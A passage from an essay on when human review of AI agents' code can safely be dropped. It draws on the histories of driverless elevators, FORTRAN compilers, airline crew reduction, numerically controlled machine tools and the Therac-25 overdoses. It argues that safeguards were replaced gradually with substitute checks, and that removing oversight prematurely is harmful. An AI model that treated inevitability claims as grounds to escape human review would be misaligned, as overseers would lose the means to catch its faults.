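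Fisher and Severini don't discuss human checks, but the same thing could happen to them. A manager who believes that code review has no future will stop training reviewers and stop paying for tools that make AI-written code easier to follow. The remaining reviewers then catch fewer faults. In the earlier example, if r drops from 30% to 20%, a review saves only $50 and no longer justifies its $60 cost. The team drops review, as the manager predicted, but the agent is no safer than before, and more faults get through than when the reviewers were good at their job.

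The forecast would then have come true, but that would give no one a reason to be glad. The outcome would look much the same from outside if the team had dropped review because the agent's fault rate had fallen to 0.1%. Someone would have to check which of the four numbers changed to tell the two cases apart. This reasoning shows only that claims of inevitability could discourage people, and experiments are needed to measure how much they do.

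### Reasons to stop early

The comparison so far has favoured patience, and the people who want to drop human checks have some good answers.

One is that waiting has drawbacks too. The television manufacturer was losing money on every circuit it tested, and an engineer who spends the day on needless reviews isn't doing other work. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delaying an action often reduces its benefits and sometimes removes the chance to take it. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but also lets the warming continue. Both acting and waiting may have irreversible effects.

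This objection is sound, and the rule accounts for it in c. Suppose an agent has written a fix for a security hole that attackers are already using, and each day without the fix costs $1,000. A one-day review would cost $1,060 in all and save $75, so the team should release the fix and review it afterwards. But the urgency of that fix is no reason to stop reviewing a redesign of the billing system that nobody needs until next month.

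Competition is a harder problem. Imagine two companies that each earn $10 million a year while both review their agents' code. If one stops, it releases products faster and earns $12 million, while the other falls to $4 million. If both stop, the extra faults leave them with $6 million each. Each company earns more by stopping, whatever the other does, but both end up earning less than when they started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example in game theory.

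A company in this position can't ignore its rival. If keeping review costs it another $30 per change in lost business, c rises to $90, which is more than the $75 the review is worth. So competition can make it rational for a single company to drop a check that is still catching serious faults. The faults remain just as serious, and if the check were worthless there would be no dilemma, because the companies would lose nothing by both stopping. The prisoners are stuck partly because they are isolated from each other and nobody can hold them both to the better choice, whereas companies have customers and regulators who can require the same check of everyone. A regulator would also count the harm to the public, which a company may leave out of its own L.

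The argument also assumes that the rival gains by dropping the check, but sometimes it doesn't. In a market where customers leave after one bad failure, the company that keeps reviewing may win. Fisher and Severini's point applies here too, since rival companies may each give up a useful check because they expect the others to do so.

The best reply is that a clear forecast is a reason to start building substitutes now. Tests, specifications and monitoring take time to develop, and if the volume of AI-written code outgrows the people available to read it, a company that has relied on reviewers alone will be in trouble. Deming would have sympathised, since he much preferred improving the process that made the faults to inspecting for them. Curious Cat's *Deming Management Concepts* quotes his view that "Dependence on inspection is hazardous and costly", though he allowed that inspecting everything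 may be necessary in extreme situations, such as when safety is at risk.

The forecast is useful for planning investments, because they pay off in the future. A company that expects to need few reviewers in three years would be unwise to plan a large permanent review department. But building an automated check and ending human review are separate decisions, and the company needs human review to judge the automated check. With the figures used earlier, a reviewer catches a serious fault in 0.15% of changes. To collect even 30 such catches, and see whether the automated check would have found 24 of them (the 80% in the example), the company has to run both checks on about 20,000 changes. If it expects to stop reviewing in two years, it has to begin that comparison while it still has good reviewers.

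## Elevators and compilers: what their histories show

Elevators and compilers, the two favourite examples in inevitability analogies, are both well documented. The records help show whether people dropped the human check before or after they had something to replace it, and whether those who held out were merely afraid.

The switch to driverless elevators took decades. Some people had been riding without operators since around 1900, and the Empire State Building still employed 100 operators eighteen years after New York's operators went on strike in 1945. In the popular story, as told on the technology site Gizmodo, "everything changed" with that strike, and before it people who walked into the first driverless elevators walked straight out again to find the operator.

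### From the push button to the automatic car

The architectural historian Lee Gray has traced the change in a long series of magazine articles. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators* begins in 1886, when John Clark, a Boston engineer, patented an elevator with one button for up and one for down. The rider had to keep pressing the button until the car reached the right floor. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington improved on this with a button for every floor, which the rider pressed only once. He also added a switch that stopped people on the landings from calling the car away while it was occupied, but his elevator could serve only one passenger or group at a time. In the mid-1890s Cyprien Mailloux, an electrical engineer, designed a system for "unskilled persons" in private houses. It wouldn't run with any landing door open, an early form of interlock, and he wanted a notice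 on every landing to warn of this.

Private houses and then small apartment buildings adopted push-button elevators between the 1890s and about 1910. If fear of riding without an operator had been the main obstacle, it should have been one there too. This isn't conclusive, because people get used to a small elevator they ride every day, but the obvious difference between an apartment house and an office tower was the traffic.

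The early machines couldn't have served an office tower. As Gray explains, they stopped level with the floor reliably only if they ran slowly, and they answered one call at a time. Engineers solved the levelling problem in the early 1920s. In 1925 David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, engineers at Otis, solved the problem of single calls with a system that became known as collective control. It stored every call, and the car picked up everyone going the same way. A car taking a passenger down from the eighth floor, for example, would stop at the fifth and then the third if people there were waiting to go down.

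The three engineers designed versions with and without an operator. In one version with an operator, the operator only pressed the floor buttons, worked the doors and started the car. The control panel still had a set of switches for emergencies and other special cases, which Elevator World takes as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings. Another version, for department stores, stopped at every floor so the operator could announce the goods on sale there. Owners could also buy dual control, a compromise in which an operator drove the car during rush hours and passengers pressed the buttons the rest of the day.

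The doors were still a problem. The Otis version without an operator didn't have power-operated doors, although these existed by then. Gray suggests that the door systems of the time may have seemed unsafe with nobody watching them. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves, and owners of busy buildings typically didn't install the system.

Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* describes how engineers gradually automated the job of watching the doorway. In 1929 two inventors applied for a patent, which went to Westinghouse, on a light beam that kept the doors open or reopened them when a passenger broke it. In the 1930s another company offered a rubber edge that reversed the door when it touched someone. In a 1952 patent, William Bruns and Samuel Davis of Otis wrote that an attendant "acts as a guard to prevent passengers being struck by a closing door", and that self-service cars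 had no such guard. Their device created an electric field around the door's edge and reversed the door when a body came within four inches. By 1956 other engineers were laying pressure mats in front of elevators, because closing doors scared some passengers even if the doors never touched them.

### Technology, wages and fear

The light beam was on sale by 1932, so missing technology can't explain the whole delay. The Second World War explains some of it, because elevator development more or less stopped. Operators were also cheap. In 1927 an Otis representative told building owners that two apartment-house elevators running day and night needed four operators, who together cost about $4,000 a year.

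By 1963 the savings from automatic elevators looked larger. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) retells a news report from that November, when the Empire State Building was about to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators. The management expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators. That implies a saving of at least $2,000,000 / (5 × 65), or about $6,150 per operator per year. Consumer prices had risen by roughly three-quarters since 1927, so in real terms an operator cost about three and a half times as much as in 1927. The comparison is rough, because the 1927 figure is for apartment houses and the 1963 figure is for the Empire State Building, but a difference of that size would persuade many owners to automate.

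The 1945 strike gave owners another reason to want automatic elevators. According to Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945), 11,000 operators and other maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings at the morning rush hour, and thousands of people climbed the stairs, some in the Empire State Building. SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, the union's own account, says about 1.5 million people wouldn't cross the picket lines or climb the stairs. By the fifth day, the mayor was saying the strike had cost employers and workers millions of dollars, according to Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945).

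It is much less clear that the strike caused the change. The strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which made another strike less of a threat. According to the president of the operators' union, New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963. These are round numbers, but they put most of the decline well after the strike. Parziale (2021), who studied the strike as an example of solidarity between workers, describes the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 as employers' response to the strikes of that period. None of these accounts shows owners ordering automatic elevators because of the 1945 strike.

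Fear did play a part, mostly near the end. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes how Westinghouse installed a recorded voice in a New York office building in 1954 to reassure passengers and tell them which button to press. The *New Yorker* reported at the time that the public "remains leery of" self-service elevators, and that owners would have operators run many of the new automatic cars until tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves. In those buildings, passengers' fear kept operators in elevators that could already run without them. The evidence is a humorous magazine article and two manufacturers' belief that a talking elevator would sell, so we can't tell how many buildings kept operators for this reason or for how long.

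Some of the fear in 1963 was about personal safety rather than the machine. Young women refused to board empty cars and waited for a group, because they felt safer in a crowd. A few newer buildings put television cameras in their elevators, and a doorman watched the screens in the lobby. One doorman described spotting a stranger this way and throwing him out. Operators had witnessed what happened in the car as well as driving it, and these buildings replaced that human check with another.

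Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but the order of events suggests a rough answer. Busy buildings needed operators until the 1920s because the technology to replace them did not yet exist, and trouble with doors probably explains some of the delay over the next 25 years. Operators' low wages gave owners little reason to hurry. In buildings that already had automatic cars, passengers' fear seems to have kept operators in place for a few more years. This history does not fit well with the claim that the technology was ready and only nervous passengers delayed its use.

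### What took over from the operator

The main protection against the worst elevator accident, a falling car, was always a brake rather than the operator. In New York in 1854, Elisha Otis demonstrated a device that stopped the car if its cable snapped, according to Scientific American's *Hold the Elevator* (2013). That was long before anyone patented a push button, and elevators kept the brake when they lost their operators a century later.

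Operators were supposed to keep people from falling down the shaft, but they sometimes failed. Elevator World's *A History of Elevator Doors* quotes an inventor, Charles Judson, who in 1892 blamed open shaft doors partly on "the negligence or carelessness of the attendant". People had died because doors were left open. An interlock does this job better than a person who may be tired or distracted, so it improved on the human check even while operators were still at work.

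Engineers then made such protections compulsory. *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021), an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), traces the national safety code that the society first published in 1921 and later named A17. Before that, a few cities had written their own rules from field experience, anecdotes and accident reports. The new code covered door interlocks, the brakes that stop a falling car and the buffers at the bottom of the shaft. Its committee ran tests with the US Bureau of Standards, and many of the limits they set are still valid.

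The code also changed as operators left. An operator could tell people that the car was full, but passengers on their own tended to crowd in, so the 1955 edition required passenger elevators to handle 25% more than their rated load. This is a good example of a substitute check, because somebody noticed that operators had been preventing overloading and changed the design to allow for it.

New York's elevator speed limit shows how regulators can relax a rule in a sensible order. The city's 1911 building code limited elevators to 700 feet per minute, about eight miles per hour, because of what a human operator could manage. The architects of the Empire State Building wanted up to 1,200. Automatic controls could stop a car accurately at that speed. The code committee persuaded the city to change the rule, but the change would come too late for the building's opening in May 1931. Otis installed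 the faster elevators but ran them at no more than 700 feet per minute. Once the new rule was in force, the company could adjust the controls and have the city inspect the cars at the higher speed.

The builders were confident that the old limit would be lifted and planned their building accordingly, but they still obeyed the limit. The Empire State Building also kept its operators for more than thirty years after automatic controls took over stopping the cars. Owners and engineers replaced the operator's tasks one at a time, so they could see how each substitute worked while a person was still in the car.

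Elevators lost the operator who was present on every ride, but people never stopped checking them. The engineers' society helped set up programmes to qualify inspectors, and its inspectors' committee drew up checklists for them. New York City still requires a test of each elevator every year and a more demanding one every five years. Someone who cites elevators as a reason to let an AI system work unwatched should therefore also accept the equivalent of the safety code and the inspectors.

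### What programmers resisted in the 1950s

There is also a popular story about compilers, in which proud programmers fought progress and lost. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar tells it as a lesson for programmers who doubt AI and hopes they will "not make the same mistakes".

Much of this story comes from John Backus, who led the team at IBM that built the compiler for FORTRAN, an early programming language for scientists and engineers. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (1976), Backus recalls that many programmers saw themselves as a priesthood, guarding skills too difficult for ordinary people. They wanted simple tools to reduce their own drudgery, but responded with "hostility and derision" to plans to open programming to others. When two researchers at MIT, Laning and Zierler, built the first compiler for algebraic formulas, their colleagues ignored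 it for years.

Programmers also had a good reason to be sceptical. "Automatic programming" systems made the computer run five or ten times slower, and computer time was very expensive. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, adds that enthusiasts had promoted some of these systems as having "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user", but they turned out to be clumsy and full of exceptions. His own team made even more ambitious claims, and in a talk about the project, *Transcript of Presentation*, he called the scepticism they met "not really unreasonable".

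The doubts Backus describes were mostly about speed and whether a machine could ever match a programmer's ingenuity, and much less about wrong translations. This made the dispute fairly easy to settle, because anyone can time two programs. Backus's team believed few people would accept FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so they spent most of their effort on speed.

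The possible savings were large. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up between a quarter and half of the machine's time. If programmers and machine cost the same and debugging took half the machine's time, programming and debugging made up three-quarters of the total cost.

IBM released the FORTRAN compiler in April 1957. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 statements in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He estimated that the job might have taken three days by hand. His first run gave a wrong answer because of a mistake in one of his own FORTRAN statements, which he found without looking at the machine's memory. The team admitted that a single example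 picked by a system's inventors proves little.

Better evidence soon came from Backus (1958), *Automatic Programming*, which cites the Service Bureau Corporation, a contract programming company that kept careful records. Its cost per working instruction was about a quarter as high with FORTRAN as with hand coding, and users found that the programs ran at about the same speed. By late 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for some 66 machines. Haldar restates this as more than half of all the code running on IBM computers, but the figure covers only one model, the IBM 704. Backus didn't know how much IBM 650 owners were using the versions written for that model.

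FORTRAN won over most of its users in about eighteen months because measurements addressed their main objection. People who doubted earlier systems had reason to wait for such measurements. Addressing doubts about AI-written code in the same way would require measuring its serious faults, and the history of FORTRAN can't substitute for that.

Backus was recounting his own success, and he called his recollections "definitely biased impressions". For years he said his team had taken the idea of algebraic notation from a demonstration at MIT, until he saw a letter he had written in May 1954 showing that the project was already under way before the visit. His usage figures from 1958 deserve more trust than his memory, two decades later, of what other programmers were like.

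### How compilers earned their users' trust

The FORTRAN compiler's makers, at least, read the code it produced. In 1956 they began to see pieces of compiled code that looked so different from the original program that they assumed the compiler had made an error. When they studied the code carefully, they found that it was correct. The 1957 design also let customers have the output in a symbolic form they could read and change. This supports Dash's memory of programmers who looked at the assembly code before they learned to trust it, though it doesn't show how many did.

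The compiler had bugs when IBM released it. Customers all over the country reported them by telegram, letter and phone until late summer. Hal Stern, a member of the team, passed each problem to whoever had written that part of the compiler, then sent punched cards with the correction to every installation. Because everyone had the same compiler, a bug that one customer found could soon be fixed on all the others' machines. Today's most popular compilers have far more users who can report bugs.

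Bug reports are useful because a compiler that mistranslates a program today will normally mistranslate it again tomorrow. A user can send the program to the developers, who can reproduce the error, fix the compiler and keep the program as a permanent test. A fault that appears in one run in a thousand is much harder to find, and it is harder to confirm that it has been fixed.

In 1957 FORTRAN's users had a 51-page manual but no official standard. Two years later, while trying to describe another language, Backus found that the lack of precise definitions was causing difficulties, so he adapted a notation from the logician Emil Post. He believed that only Peter Naur read his paper. Naur improved the notation and used it in 1960 to define the language ALGOL 60. The notation gives exact rules for how a program may be written, but what the program means is usually still described in ordinary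 prose. FORTRAN got its first official standard in 1966. After that, programmers and compiler developers who disagreed about a result could consult an agreed text.

Trust in compilers therefore came from years of writing standards, collecting tests and correcting faults. Developers of coding agents could do similar work, but it won't happen just because time passes.

### The checking that never stopped

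Compilers still have bugs. To find them, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct result under the language's rules. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the others', it was probably wrong.

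Researchers testing compilers with randomly generated programs reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and also produced wrong code without warning. Random programs contain combinations of code that people rarely write, so the count doesn't show how often an ordinary programmer meets such a bug, but it does show that many bugs remained after decades of heavy use. The method also depended on a precise language definition.

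CompCert, a compiler from a French team led by Xavier Leroy, did much better. It comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. Csmith's creators found a few errors in CompCert, but only in parts the proof didn't cover. One arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and didn't find it producing any wrong code. A proof is probably the strongest substitute check available, though people still have to make sure that it describes the right language and the right machine.

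Compilers are also open to sabotage. In a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly gave intruders a way into certain programs. The altered compiler could also pass the change on whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Reading the source code of the compiler or the affected programs would not reveal the tampering. David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, later developed a defence in which a second, independent compiler rebuilds the first from its source code, and the rebuilt version then compiles that source again. If the result is identical to the original compiler, the original matches its source. This works only if the compiler is deterministic, since otherwise the two could differ even without tampering.

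In aviation, people still sometimes check what a compiler has produced. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into five levels by how bad a failure would be, with level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Compilers sometimes add instructions that don't correspond to any line the programmer wrote, as Backus's team noticed in 1956. At level A, developers have to verify that these additions to the object code (the translated program that the machine runs) are correct, in addition to testing the original program.

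The literal answer to "Do you review your compiler output?" is that most programmers don't, but some engineers who write flight software have to. Both groups can use the same technology. The engineers keep the extra check because a single missed fault could kill everyone on board, which is the L in the earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worthwhile.

### The two histories side by side

The table sets both histories against the six properties that make a human check easier to give up.

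| Property | Elevators | Compilers |
|---|---|---|
| A specification | A national safety code from 1921, with a new overload rule in 1955 | A manual in 1957 and an official FORTRAN standard in 1966 |
| Deterministic output | The controls answered the same calls in the same way | The same program gave the same translation, so developers could reproduce a fault |
| Rapid and visible failure | Passengers noticed a missed floor at once, but worn parts needed an inspector | Users noticed crashes, but wrong code could stay hidden for years |
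| A physical or logical backstop | A brake from 1854, then door interlocks and door sensors | Tests of the finished program, and extra verification for the most critical aircraft software |
| Bounded harm | Usually one car | No fixed limit, since one fault can affect many programs |
| No errors from pursuing a goal | None | None, although Thompson showed that a person could plant a hidden fault |

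Elevators and compilers both have most of these properties, so their histories can't show which ones were essential. Finding out would require a different case, such as a technology that lacked a specification and lost its human check anyway. The two histories also can't show how often removing a check goes well, since people cite them because they went well.

People tell these stories with more confidence than the safety evidence supports. The elevator histories give no accident rates from before and after the operators left. They show that owners and regulators were satisfied, which is some evidence that the new elevators were safe enough, but not evidence of how much the risk changed.

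The two changes also happened at very different speeds. More than seventy years passed between Clark's push buttons and the departure of most of New York's elevator operators, while FORTRAN became the main way of programming the IBM 704 in about eighteen months. Those eighteen months cover only how long people took to start using the compiler. A forecast about AI-written code would need the date when they stopped reading the compiler's output, which Backus didn't record.

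## Four disputes over removing a human check

Elevators and compilers are popular examples partly because removing the human check caused so little trouble. In other cases, people argued publicly over removing a check, or learned what it did only after it was gone, and investigators recorded the arguments. Four of these cases involve airline crews, factory machine tools, a radiation machine and computer evidence in court.

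### From three in the cockpit to two

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat at a panel behind the two pilots and looked after the engines, fuel and other systems. From 1948, US rules required one on transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule and began to judge each new design by the crew's workload. It soon approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, and according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981.

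The dispute escalated after August 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) protested. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* mentions an agreement with the union that averted a walkout on 2 March 1981, and three days later President Reagan appointed a task force. Its members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA operations chief and an Air Force general, had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and planned aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767.

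McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, set out both sides of the dispute over whether airliners needed a third crew member. Manufacturers, airlines and some pilots wanted crews of two. They cited the safety record of the DC-9 and 737, and argued that automation had taken over so much of the third person's work that he might get bored and distract the others. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) and the flight engineers' union replied that automation was less reliable than its makers claimed, that two pilots could be overwhelmed at difficult moments, and that a third crew member helped to spot other aircraft. ALPA conceded that a third crew member might one day be unnecessary. The task force noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

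McLucas and his colleagues refused to explain the whole dispute by jobs and profits. Pilots lose their jobs if needless costs ruin their airline, and manufacturers lose sales if their aircraft crash.

An FAA study had found significantly fewer accidents per flight with two-person crews, after excluding accidents that the crew couldn't have influenced. The task force applied the FAA's criteria more consistently and excluded another 50 accidents. Two-person crews then had a slightly higher accident rate, though not significantly. Boeing claimed that its figures proved two-person crews were safer. The task force accepted Boeing's data but rejected its conclusion, because in most of the accidents nothing indicated that crew size had mattered.

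The task force then made its own comparison of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Accident investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
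| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the top row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries to passengers and crew on Boeing 747s. The bottom row favours crews of three because their flights were longer, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9 (the rate per departure divided by the rate per hour). The task force thought departures were the better measure because most accidents happen near airports, but someone who preferred hours could have used the same accidents to argue the opposite.

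Some of the other evidence favoured crews of three. In voluntary reports to a NASA database, crews of two seemed to stray from their assigned altitude significantly more often than crews of three. When crews of three reported a near miss that they had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is close to the figure of about 33% expected if all three were equally good at spotting other aircraft, and it doesn't show how often the pilots would have seen the aircraft a moment later anyway.

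McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and that crews of two were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim goes further than the first, because a comparison can miss a real difference, especially with events as rare as airline accidents. But jets with two-person crews had made more than 19 million departures in over 14 years, so even a proportionally large undetected difference would have been small in absolute terms.

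The task force unanimously found that the FAA had been right about the DC-9-80. It said two pilots could "potentially" fly the 757 and 767 safely, subject to certification. It also asked the FAA to hire software experts, bring working airline pilots into the certification process and test combinations of equipment failures.

The decision was a defeat for ALPA, but the argument continued. Eastern Air Lines, the 757's first customer, agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat, according to Key.Aero, and the aircraft nearly entered service that way. Two-person crews eventually became standard. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* now presents the change as one the union accepted only after rigorous testing had proved it safe, and uses it to argue against cutting crews further.

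### From two pilots to one

The next proposal was to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other slept. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* names Airbus and the business-jet maker Dassault as its advocates. They cited the pilot shortage and the better rest pilots would get in a proper bed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered allowing it from as early as 2027. AviTrader (2023) reported that the agency had in mind the most advanced airliners, such as the Airbus A350.

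Airlines would benefit because some long flights that now need three or four pilots could leave with two. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objected that the real purpose was to stretch the limits on working hours, and that the industry's next step would be one pilot for the whole flight. *Safety Starts With 2*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation, calls any such reduction "cost-cutting sold as innovation".

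European rules require two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet. EASA wanted any change to these rules to keep flights at least as safe as they are today, and it commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether one pilot could do that. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines results from surveys, interviews, literature reviews and two sets of simulator experiments. In the concept the researchers tested, one pilot left the cockpit for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and hear a briefing.

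Waking up turned out to be a serious problem, because people can remain mentally impaired for up to 35 minutes afterward and judge their own condition poorly. The procedure therefore barred the returning pilot from acting or making decisions for 15 minutes, but most pilots in one experiment had trouble obeying it. A captain who has just returned to the cockpit is unlikely to sit and watch when something is going wrong. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

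The second pilot is also a check on the first. In one simulated emergency, the pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. A pilot can also notice that a colleague is falling ill from their odd answers or the colour of their skin. An earlier simulation suggested that this takes about 90 seconds on average. The researchers found no sensor that was as good, particularly at detecting partial incapacitation, and no technology that could cross-check every kind of decision. Healthy pilots also use the toilet about every two hours, and a lone pilot couldn't leave the controls to do so.

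Not every result counted against the idea. Crews responded to an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Rutten and colleagues also lacked details of manufacturers' planned systems, so they couldn't estimate how much those would help. They concluded that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot is equally safe, which is a weaker finding than that it is less safe.

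EASA had already moved its target date from 2027 to 2030, as Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. In November 2025, EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025) removed the concept of smaller crews from the agency's strategic priorities, saying that better cockpit technology and more research must come first. The agency now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that would lighten the workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. EASA expects that technology to prove its benefit in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews again. ALPA's *RCO Update The Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not gone away.

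*FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has ended a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain business jets, about 1,250 aircraft in all. The change took effect on 29 September 2026, according to *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026). These jets are much smaller than airliners, but the case shows that a regulator can restore a human check decades after waiving it.

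The aviation industry accepted the removal of the flight engineer but has held back the next reduction, to one pilot awake, for two reasons. In 1981, regulators could examine millions of flights already flown with the smaller crew, while no comparable record exists for large airliners flown with one pilot awake. After the flight engineer was removed, two pilots could also still check each other, and the next reduction would end that.

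The burden of proof also differed. The task force saw no safety case for a third crew member because the statistics were inconclusive, whereas EASA, faced with inconclusive research, saw no safety case for removing the second pilot. If airlines had been required in 1981 to prove beyond doubt that two people were as safe as three, they might have kept the flight engineer for many more years, at considerable expense and perhaps for no benefit.

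### Who controls the machine tool

In a machine shop of the 1940s, a skilled machinist guided the cutting tool and watched the metal take shape. Engineers developed two ways to automate this. With record-playback, the machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from a drawing and coded it as numbers for the machine to follow. Both methods saved labour, but only record-playback needed the machinist's skill to produce the instructions.

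The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that industry chose numerical control over equally promising methods because those methods left control of production with skilled workers rather than with managers and programmers. He denied that numerical control won on technical or economic merit. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it in a laboratory rather than a factory, and the US Air Force created the market for it.

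The timing fits his argument. General Electric, which worked on record-playback, had the largest strike in its history in 1946. In *Social Choice in Machine Design*, Noble describes managers who saw record-playback as flawed because they would still need machinists to make the recordings. Suppliers offered numerical control as a "management system". The military spent $62 million on its development alone, and small firms could not afford the machines.

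The choice of numerical control over record-playback could also be explained on engineering grounds. Record-playback can only repeat what a machinist is able to make, and the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curved surfaces that are very hard to cut by hand. *Numerical Control* (1991), an insider's account by J. Francis Reintjes, who had directed the MIT laboratory, is mostly about solving engineering problems. A specialist in numerical control also wrote to The New York Review of Books that Noble's argument "just does not work for the chosen industry". He didn't have the book in front of him and seems to have relied on a review of it and his memory of an earlier article, so his letter is better evidence of disagreement in the trade than of a mistake in the book.

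Scholars have also questioned the link between the technology and control. The sociologist Bryn Jones studied British engineering plants and reported in 1982 that numerical control had no single effect on skill, and that much depended on the products, the unions and how each firm organised its work. Noble himself described a factory in Norway where machine operators edited the programs. Norwegian law gave workers a say over new technology. Managers who wanted control could use numerical control to get it, but buying the machines didn't by itself determine who had control.

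Noble's case is strongest on the Air Force, because a customer who pays for development and then buys the product affects which technology survives. His claim about motives is harder to test. A manager who wanted complicated parts and a manager who wanted obedient workers would both have chosen numerical control, and many managers presumably wanted both. To separate the two motives, a historian would need to look at shops that made only simple parts, for which record-playback would have been adequate, and compare those that had labour trouble with those that didn't.

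The machinist's check also didn't disappear as planned. Somebody still had to stand by numerically controlled machines to deal with worn tools, flawed metal and errors in the program. Record-playback, which later returned in digital form, was a serious alternative to numerical control, but a very rich customer preferred numerical control. An inevitability analogy leaves out this history by treating the technology that won as the one that had to win.

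### The Therac-25

The designers of the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, removed a mechanical safeguard and relied on software instead. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructs what went wrong.

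The machine could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target mounted on a turntable. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the strong beam would hit the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

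The company was confident largely because the Therac-25's software had evolved from that of the earlier machines, which had been in use for years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the number. The US regulator also reasoned by comparison, requiring AECL only to show that the Therac-25 was substantially equivalent to a product already on the market.

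Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not register corrections made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. After the beam struck the patient, the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't properly explain, and indicated that he had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators often did after the machine's frequent minor faults, and the beam struck him again. He died of his injuries five months later.

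Hospital staff had suspected overdoses since the first accident, but AECL told them that the machine couldn't cause one. Its engineers came to Tyler, failed to reproduce the fault and found nothing wrong. The clinic started using the machine again, and four days later it fatally injured another patient. The clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with the operator until they could produce the error at will. Fast typing triggered the error, so an experienced operator was more likely to cause it than a cautious beginner or a visiting engineer.

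A physicist in Chicago who worked with a Therac-20 heard about the accidents and found the same error in that machine's software. Students there had sometimes made the machine blow fuses by entering data in unusual ways, but the older hardware interlocks had stopped the beam and no patient was hurt. The Therac-20's good record therefore depended on both the software and the interlocks, but AECL had credited it entirely to the software.

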